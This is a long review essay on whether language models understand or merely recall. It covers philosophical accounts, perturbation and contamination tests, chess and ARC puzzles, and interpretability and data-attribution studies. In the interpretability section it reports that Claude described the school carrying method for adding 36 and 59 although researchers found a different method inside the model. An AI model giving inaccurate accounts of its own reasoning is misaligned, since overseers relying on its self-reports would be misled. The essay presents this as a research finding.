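Cappelen and Dever also ask why anyone would accept that Claude correctly named the capital of Spain but deny that it knew the answer. Teachers give tests because correct answers are evidence of knowledge. The challenge is fair, and a model that only recalled the answer could still know it, since people know most facts only because they remember them. Another claim in their network is weaker. They say that anything able to select answers to suit questions can reason, but recall also selects suitable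 answers from those already stored. Their argument therefore gives much more support to the claim that models know things than to the claim that they reason.

### More than one kind of understanding

The word "understanding" may cover several abilities that usually occur together in people. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished two of them in a paper on language and thought in language models. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's words and grammar, while functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning and factual knowledge. They point out that the two depend on largely different parts of the human brain. Some people who have lost most of their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic and solve logic puzzles.

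"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" found the models of the time close to human level in formal competence but patchy in functional competence. Newer models are much better at reasoning tasks, so that assessment is out of date. The distinction still matters, because if grammar and thought can exist separately in people, a well-formed paragraph is poor evidence of the thought that normally goes with it.

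In 2023, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed a more general pluralism, suggesting that language models may have a different mode of understanding, with its own strengths and limits. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their definition of understanding as causal knowledge about concepts and the relationships among them, where concepts are internal models of outside things and of oneself. The 2026 review also describes a framework that separates ability-based accounts of understanding from model-based ones. A machine that does well on tests may understand by an ability-based account but not by a model-based one, if it lacks an adequate internal model of the subject.

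Mitchell has since called AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. According to Quanta Magazine, she proposes six principles for testing it and wants researchers to adapt the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. She also cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, as a warning. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but he was responding to tiny movements that his questioners made without realizing it. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) also recommends learning from research on animals. Scientists have looked for cognition in apes, bees and even slime moulds, so an unfamiliar structure alone does not rule it out.

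Pluralism can become a way of avoiding the question. If every surprising ability gets its own kind of understanding, no system can fail to understand, and "alien understanding" just means doing well for unknown reasons. Pluralists can best reply by requiring each proposed kind to come with predictions about what a system can and can't do. Principled understanding meets this standard, because a system that has it should succeed on cases it has never seen. So does the distinction between formal and functional competence, which predicts that a system could write perfect sentences and still reason badly. "Alien intelligence" does not yet make such definite predictions, though Mitchell's proposed tests might lead to a concept that does.

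### Thinking without consciousness

Masley (2026) argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that understanding does not require inner experience. Some people deny that models understand because they think models lack such experience. Masley uses Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is the experience of what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. In his view, thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and where they do, they need only forms of access consciousness that current models can have. He does not claim that models have experiences or minds like human ones.

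He compares "thinking" with "lifting". Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. A critic can reply that lifting was never a mental activity, whereas grasping a point seems to involve an experience, the moment when it suddenly makes sense. People do have that experience, but they also have it about mistaken ideas, so it is an unreliable sign of understanding. Someone who hasn't felt it can explain why a 3×9 board has no covering as well as someone who has.

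A person may still reserve the word "understanding" for beings with experiences. Masley's more important point is that many people who say AI can't really think go on to conclude that it will never discover anything or follow an argument into unfamiliar territory. Those conclusions are predictions about abilities, and they need their own evidence.

### One answer from one obscure book

Suppose that a village church tower leans because its builders put one side on the bed of a filled-in stream, and that only one county history explains this. A user asks a model without search access why the tower leans. The model recalls the explanation and gives it clearly and correctly. The user, who is unfamiliar with the tower, is impressed.

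Bender and Koller would say that a model trained only on text has reproduced the form of the historian's explanation without its meaning, which the reader now supplies. On Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, the village's name in the paragraph can refer to the village, just as Luke could refer to Peano after reading one sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call the paragraph meaningless, but they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such text, so the user can learn why the tower leans even if the model has understood nothing.

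Beckmann and Queloz would judge whether the model understood by how it produced the paragraph. If it only reproduced a memorized passage, they would say it did not understand. If it had linked the tower to the stream bed in a way that survives rewording, it would have some state-of-the-world understanding. The user could also ask whether the tower would lean if the builders had dug down to solid rock. A good model would probably answer no, because many texts about building discuss soft ground. That answer would connect an obscure fact with a general principle, which is part of what philosophers mean by understanding. The user would still have no reason to think the model had inferred why the tower leans without relying on an explanation in its training text.

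Cappelen and Dever would take the answer as evidence that the model understood the question and knows about the tower. Relying on a single source doesn't undermine this, because a villager who had read the same book would also know about the tower, and nobody would expect the villager to rediscover the stream. But the answer doesn't support their further claim about reasoning, because remembering the right passage was enough to produce it.

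On Mitchell and Krakauer's definition, understanding requires causal knowledge, which a model can lack even when it writes a correct paragraph about a cause. A pluralist could credit the model with a remarkable memory and test separately whether it understands causes. Few people would see a need to test a villager who has walked on wet ground and knows that heavy things sink into it.

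## Tests that change the question

A user can test the model that explained the leaning tower by asking whether the tower would also lean on solid rock. Researchers use similar checks, called perturbation tests, in which they alter a familiar question and see whether the answer changes as it should. A model that works out its answers should adjust to the change, but one that has only recalled an answer will often repeat it when the new question calls for a different one.

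### One riddle in three versions

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and still leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday.

A tester can paraphrase the cowboy riddle and keep the trick. For example, a sheriff came to the village on Friday, spent three nights at the inn and left on Friday. The answer is still that Friday is the horse's name. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick by changing one word, so that the cowboy rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

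| Original | Paraphrase | Altered version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horse | The horse | Three days have passed | The solver followed the change, as reasoning would |
| The horse | The horse | The horse | The solver recalled the answer that goes with this riddle |
| The horse | No good answer | The horse | The solver's memory depends on the riddle's exact words |
| No good answer | No good answer | Three days have passed | The solver took every version literally and missed the trick |

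One riddle is weak evidence of whether a model is recalling or reasoning. The model may have seen the altered version too, and if it gets that version wrong in a new way, the edit may simply have made the question harder. Researchers therefore compare many pairs of questions and look at which wrong answers the model gives. The clearest sign of recall is when a model answers the altered question with the original's answer. For example, a model with 32 billion weights kept giving the old answers to school problems after researchers had changed a number.

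People do this as well. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. They recall an answer without checking the question, but that doesn't mean they can't reason.

### Looking for the test in the training data

A more direct approach is to look for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. In a March 2026 audit, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar tried three ways of detecting it. They tested six models on questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers have often used to compare models.

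Reddy M and Karmakar began by searching the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results, along with the correct answer. This was true of 13.8% of the questions. In philosophy the rate was 66.7%, but that is only six questions out of nine. They also estimate that contamination adds about four points to the average score. They calculated this gain by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it.

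Next, they had GPT-4o reword another 100 questions without changing the answers. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that described people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The fall to 54.5% is a drop of 7.0 points, although the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 11.5. An indirect description can also make a question harder, because the solver must first work out what it refers to. GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases, which it had written itself.

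DeepSeek-R1's results look wrong. It answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options, while DeepSeek had reported about 91% on the full exam. A fault in how Reddy M and Karmakar's software read the model's answers seems the more likely cause, though they attribute the score to an unusual form of memorization.

Finally, the researchers hid part of each question and asked the models to restore it. In one task they hid a wrong option and counted any reply that shared at least half of its words as a success. In the other they hid the longest word in the question. On average, the models succeeded at one or both tasks for 72.5% of the questions. The paper treats this as strong evidence of memorization because someone choosing words at random would almost never succeed, but a good reader can use context to guess what is missing. For example,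 the hidden word in "What gas do plants release during ____?" is probably "photosynthesis". The models also reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time. This is stronger evidence of memorization, though it includes some easy guesses, since a list with "increases" and "stays the same" will often include "decreases".

All such checks are limited because developers rarely list what they train on. A web search can show that a question is online, but not that a developer used the page. Developers also train on books, licensed collections and text written by other models. The training text may contain a translation of the question, or a blog post that discusses it but shares none of its eight-word sequences. Even if the question was in the training text, the model may not have stored the answer.

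### Riddles without the trick

Researchers can alter a question without knowing anything about the training data. Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton took 30 riddles from the web and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, you have 10 peaches, someone takes away 7, and you now have 7. In the altered version, someone takes away 3. The researchers gave each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times and asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation.

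The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the genuine ones. The overall averages, 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people, don't show this difference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right overall and usually answered the altered riddles literally, although it did somewhat worse on them than on the genuine ones. Every other model answered more than a third of the altered riddles as if they contained a trick.

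The researchers also tested how well the models had memorized the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). Recall explains this pattern better than a general weakness at riddles, which would lower scores on both versions, because the same stored answer is right for one version and wrong for the other.

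The models that Fascendini and colleagues tested gave inventive answers on 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and 49.7% of trials with altered ones. The content of the question therefore made a considerable difference, though a smaller one than it made to people. Fascendini and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models do not evaluate a question's content to decide whether it needs a trick.

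The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the models. Many of the altered riddles still ask how something is possible, which makes a trick a reasonable guess. Each person answered six questions, three of each kind in random order, and could notice that some had no trick. The models saw each question on its own. They also answered with thinking turned off, so the study shows what models do when they answer quickly. They might have avoided many of these mistakes if they had worked through the question first.

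### Invented names and rewritten programs

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, was the forerunner of many of these studies. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The models' accuracy varied from one version to another and generally fell when the numbers changed. In another test, the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

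In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, using rules to keep each new text consistent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, the dead and injured must still add up to the total. They always gave the model the text, so answering required no prior knowledge of the subject.

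All nine models did worse on the invented texts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop on any one type of reasoning question was 15.7 points, for a small open model. Across all questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which increased its error rate by more than three quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

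However, only 1.0–3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about the invented texts matched the answer for the real article. Tighidet and colleagues take this as evidence that direct recall of stored answers was not the main cause of the errors.

This is good evidence about the errors, but much weaker evidence about the successes on the real texts. The altered riddles still looked like the originals, so they could prompt the old answer, whereas an invented space programme with an invented name contains little that would prompt a model to recall Apollo. A model could therefore use its memory to answer questions about the real article, or to check its answers, and then make ordinary mistakes on the invented one, where memory was no help.

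Unfamiliar names may also be harder to keep track of. Accuracy fell even on questions whose answer the text stated outright, and the drop was significant for six of the nine models. Those questions need hardly any reasoning, so part of the overall drop probably comes from difficulty reading the text. More thinking did not remove the drop either, as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B did 3.1 points worse on the invented texts at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points worse at high effort.

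*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made similar changes to software. Programmers write tests that run part of a program and compare the result with the correct value. The researchers hid that value and asked models to predict it from the code. One test, from a climate library, sets up a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes. To predict the dimensions of its temperature data, which are 90 × 180 × 1, a model has to follow the calculation through several files.

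The researchers then had an AI tool change the inputs, and ran each new test to find the correct result. All seven models did worse on the new tests. GPT-4.1-Mini fell from 66.6% to 58.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 69.1% to 65.0%. Wang and colleagues describe the old and new tests as logically identical and attribute the drop partly to memorization. But they had told the tool to design "a more complex test case" and to consider edge cases, so the new tests may well have been harder. The models also kept 83% to 94% of their original accuracy, which would be surprising if they had relied mostly on memorized results.

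### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess makes it possible to estimate how familiar a question is, because players have recorded millions of games. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The familiar positions each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the intermediate group, the researchers played ten random moves for each side from the normal opening position and kept only positions missing from the database. For the least familiar group, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

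The models had to suggest the best move. A strong chess program measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers also counted illegal moves, which matter here because the rules are the same in every position.

| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Illegal moves, familiar | Illegal moves, intermediate | Illegal moves, random |
|---|---|---|---|
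| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

A player who had fully learned the rules should not break them this often just because the pieces are in strange places. Pleiss and colleagues regard this rule-breaking as their most robust evidence that the models failed to generalize.

Some of the increase may have other causes. Kings in the open are probably in check more often, and a player in check has few legal moves. The models also received each position as a line of letters and digits, and the researchers did not try any other format. About 14% of Claude's replies were not valid chess notation, and the study counted these as illegal moves. The study had no human players for comparison, but familiarity matters to people too. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, and they lose most of that advantage when the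 pieces are placed randomly.

The researchers also gave GPT-5 more time to think. Its average loss per move fell by 77% on the familiar positions, 85% on the intermediate ones and 65% on the random ones. It still lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move on the random positions, compared with about a tenth of a pawn on the familiar ones. It used five times as many tokens on the random positions, and each token reduced the loss by a smaller percentage. Pleiss and colleagues therefore suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorization.

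At least some of the paper's own results are evidence against this interpretation. GPT-5 can't have memorized good moves for random positions, yet thinking removed almost two thirds of its losses there. In absolute terms, thinking helped most on these positions. This is better evidence that GPT-5 could reason about unfamiliar boards, slowly and unreliably, than that it was retrieving something.

### Defining a concept and using it

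A tester can also ask a model to use a fact it has just recited. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognize, write or edit examples of them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often made mistakes when applying them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

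The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers argue that a few well-chosen questions can test people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, for example, can nearly always recognize one. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, the same questions may show very little about whether it understands.

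People also fail to apply rules they know, and a model that slips once may still grasp the concept. But the gap between stating a rule and applying it matters to anyone judging a model by an impressive definition, because definitions are among the easiest things to recall. Asking for a new example takes the user only slightly more work and is much more informative.

### Puzzles made to be new

Researchers can avoid old questions altogether. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge of the world, and the organizers keep the scored ones off the web.

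For years these puzzles were a standard example of what AI could not do. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the second and harder version. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with a score of 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Leading models scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026. The table gives recent scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, with Faisal's figures for the standard setup in the last column.

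| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, listed score | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The last two columns differ because of the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Another setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Its earlier failure came partly from losing its record of what it had just tried, which is different from being unable to reason.

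In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to discover each game's rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Recall of stored answers can't explain scores like these. The model wrote itself compact notes on the state of the game and the moves it planned. In the standard setup, these notes were how it carried what it had learned into later moves, so they had a function that written reasoning sometimes lacks.

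Practice may still account for part of the improvement. Chollet and colleagues argued after the 2025 competition that the reasoning of leading models remained tied to the knowledge their training covered, which made new forms of contamination possible. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles can be well prepared without seeing any of the scored ones. People also get better at crosswords through practice, and solving a new one is not usually called recall. ARC Prize does not regard the scores as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

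A correct grid can also come from the wrong rule. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to keep the largest shape, and the largest shape in every example happens to be blue. A solver who keeps the blue shape will be right whenever the largest one is blue again. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested for this in 2025 by asking models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. Quanta Magazine reports that some models matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text, but their rules relied more often than people's on what the researchers called surface-level "shortcuts". When given pictures instead, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules when they worked from text and understated it when they worked from pictures.

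Those models came before the recent jump in scores. Changing the colours would be a simple way to test whether newer models still use such shortcuts.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the most disputed study of this kind. They used four puzzles they could enlarge without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, or 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. In another, pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who could stay with whom. A program checked every move.

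Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, which the researchers called a "complete accuracy collapse". As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same size even when they were given the algorithm.

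Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, with help from Claude and partly as a joke. He argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. Some had written that they were cutting the list of moves short. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, the models he tried did well. He also pointed out that some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them.

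The mistake about the river puzzles is real, and the results for the affected sizes mean nothing. But Claude also failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 trips. Length limits explain only some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. At around ten tokens per move, fifteen discs would need more than 300,000 tokens, and the models could use only 64,000. Ten discs would need only about 10,000, but the models failed there too.

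Occasional slips could explain these failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 1,023 in a row right. A person writing out all those moves by hand would probably slip too. So the failures don't show that the models didn't know the procedure.

Comparing the two puzzles reveals more about recall. Claude could list 31 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi but could not solve a river puzzle that needs 11 crossings. The Apple team suggested that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have had few examples to recall. This is plausible, but the gap could also arise because the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for choosing every move, while the river puzzle usually takes some trial and error.

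Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames the Apple results on a training quirk in older models. He told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this problem and that the results would be worth revisiting. Quanta gives no figures for the newer models, and Apple did not make its researchers available. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 make Bubeck's claim believable, since those games also require long plans. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that newer models have mostly pushed back the point at which they fail. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably and cares less about whether that is called reasoning.

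A better version of the test could separate these views. A researcher could place fifteen discs in a random legal arrangement and ask for the next fifty moves instead of a complete solution. The answer would be short enough for any current model to write out, a program could check it, and hardly any of the 14 million possible arrangements would have a solution on the web.

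## Looking inside the model and tracing answers to training data

The tests so far judge a model by what it writes. To find out more directly how a model arrived at an answer, researchers can examine its internal activity while it produces the answer or look for the training text that the answer depended on.

### Features and interventions

Researchers search a token's list of numbers for features, which are patterns that correspond to something people can name, such as Texas or the French language. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* compares a feature to a slider that the layers move up or down as the token passes through them.

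A model's individual neurons, the smallest units in its feed-forward layers, are poor controls for its behavior because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, avoids this problem with a "replacement model". Researchers train a new component to imitate the feed-forward layers using features that are easier to interpret. They name each feature by reading passages in which it is active, and map which features strengthen which others as the model produces an answer.

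The map describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers turn a feature up or down in the original model while it is running. If the map is right, the answer should change in a predictable way.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have learned the whole sentence, or a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Or it could have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

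The map showed features for Dallas strengthening features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for the idea of a capital, strengthened "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

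In the most informative test, the researchers took the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland and turned them on in the Dallas sentence, while turning the Texas features off. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although Dallas was still in the sentence. If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, changing the state features should not have changed the answer. The result is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step that the model never wrote down.

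The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step one, so the answer came partly from a chain of facts and partly from a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz emphasize this kind of mixture in their account of machine understanding. Each step in the chain was itself recall, and the reasoning consisted only of using the result of one step to choose the next.

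Models can't always combine two facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models given extra training on invented facts could recall each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without written working. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't use shortcuts from earlier training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* used real facts but left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but 5% of the time when it was a year.

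*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, cites work in which models represented the intermediate answer internally when they really answered in two steps. It also cites a finding that performance fell by a factor of nearly three when researchers removed the shortcuts. According to research summarized in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model's later layers often fail to use the intermediate answer even when the model has it.

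Newer models are better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, includes two-step questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Without written working, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right, compared with 31% and 7% for the older Claude Opus 4.

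### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and used a feature that works like a table entry, which says that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer.

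When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but they had found a different method inside the model. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas it learned to add through weight adjustments that made correct sums more likely. Nothing in training required its explanations to match its method. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence of whether it remembered an answer or worked it out.

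The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, which the model had to predict. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

A stored answer to this exact reference could not explain that result. The model had memorized a small table and could use it wherever a problem called for addition. This may help explain why removing the weights linked to recitation also damaged arithmetic in the model Merullo and colleagues studied. Their model was different, though, and nobody has shown that it adds the same way.

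The same kind of inspection can help explain invented answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude said it could find no record of such a person. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers artificially turned on the features for a known answer, Claude named an apparently random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess. In this model, then, the signal that it knows an answer can be active even when it doesn't have one. But turning on the features for an unfamiliar name was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, so the explanation is incomplete.

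This method misses a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The replacement model leaves part of the original's activity unexplained and takes the attention patterns as given. Some interventions worked only when features were made far stronger than normal. The Dallas result is more secure than most because the swap changed the original model's answer to the one the map predicted, but it concerns one easy sentence.

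### One direction for reasoning and recall

Mapping every answer separately is slow, so it would help to have a single internal signal that is high when a model reasons and low when it recalls. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in four open models with seven to nine billion weights.

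They compared questions such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" with questions such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" For each question they recorded the model's activity just before it began to answer. The direction is the difference between two averages:

r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions.

A question's position along this direction separated the two groups in English and Chinese and across school subjects. It also correlated with how much reasoning GPT-4o judged each question to need, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 in two of the models. Programming tasks, which usually need both abilities, fell near the boundary between the groups.

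The researchers then pushed the models' activity along the direction, towards reasoning for the reasoning questions and towards memory for the others. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points in 22 of 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. This is better evidence than sorting alone, since it shows that activity along the direction affects the answers. The researchers also selected 184 questions that a model had got wrong and for which its activity lay on the unexpected side. Pushing the activity to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%, but this result is weaker than it looks, because they had chosen only wrong answers and accuracy could not have gone down.

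In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Shaheen Nabi tested how informative such a direction is, using a very small model with 0.6 billion weights. The direction sorted 400 questions into reasoning and factual recall with 99.75% accuracy, but a simple program that used only which words each question contained reached 96%. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so most of the sorting required no information about how the model would answer.

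Nabi then compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A newly calculated direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The average cosine between the two was about 0.45 (an angle of roughly 63 degrees), where 1 would mean no change. A researcher who kept using the original direction after further training could be measuring something else.

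Even a perfect and stable direction might only identify types of question, just as a teacher can sort exam papers into mathematics and history without knowing whether any student memorized the answers. To distinguish recall from reasoning, the direction would have to separate answers to the same question that were produced in different ways. Neither study tested this, but a researcher could train one copy of a model on text containing the number of coverings for the 3×8 domino board, train another only on the rule, and compare their activity when each answers 153.

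Hong and colleagues came closest to detecting recalled answers, using the school mathematics problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. When they pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on versions with changed names and numbers than on the original published problems, as would be expected if the models had memorized some of the originals. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not tell which answers a model had recalled.

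### Estimating the influence of a document

Where an answer came from is also a question about training. In principle the test is simple: remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether it still gives the answer. Doing this for every document would be hopelessly expensive, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining. In simplified form,

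influence of document on answer ≈ a · H⁻¹d.

Here d is the small change in the weights that would make the document more probable, and a is the change that would make the answer more probable. If the two changes point the same way, training on the document helped produce the answer. The matrix H corrects for the model's errors being much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. The full matrix would have a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. A score of 1 means that, by this estimate, the document made the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

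Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare recall with simple mathematics in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on each answer. Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The rest asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution of an equation. The models wrote out their working for these.

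For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents. The figure was 30% for the larger model, which had harder factual questions. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The influential documents for these questions tended to show a method. One was JavaScript code that calculates the slope as (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that showed how to calculate a slope ranked among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

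A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when the numbers differed. This was mostly not true of factual questions. The models seem to have learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new numbers.

The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the five million documents were only a sample of the training data and the answers to many factual questions were also missing from the top 500. Perhaps the mathematical answers came from rare documents outside the sample. The better evidence is that the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, and those documents did not rank among the most influential. The estimates also covered only the feed-forward layers and left out the later training that turned the models into assistants. Ruis and colleagues fairly describe their findings as "evidence,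 and not proof". The findings also come from easy mathematics and two models that are now old.

More recent work raises doubts about how accurate these estimates are. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each one from. The type of influence function that Ruis's team had used recovered 70% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, and 45% when 50 differently worded documents did. With TRAK, a rival method, the share fell from about 90% to below 10%. On a second task, in which the model learned invented rules for sorting objects, no method of this kind recovered more than 32%.

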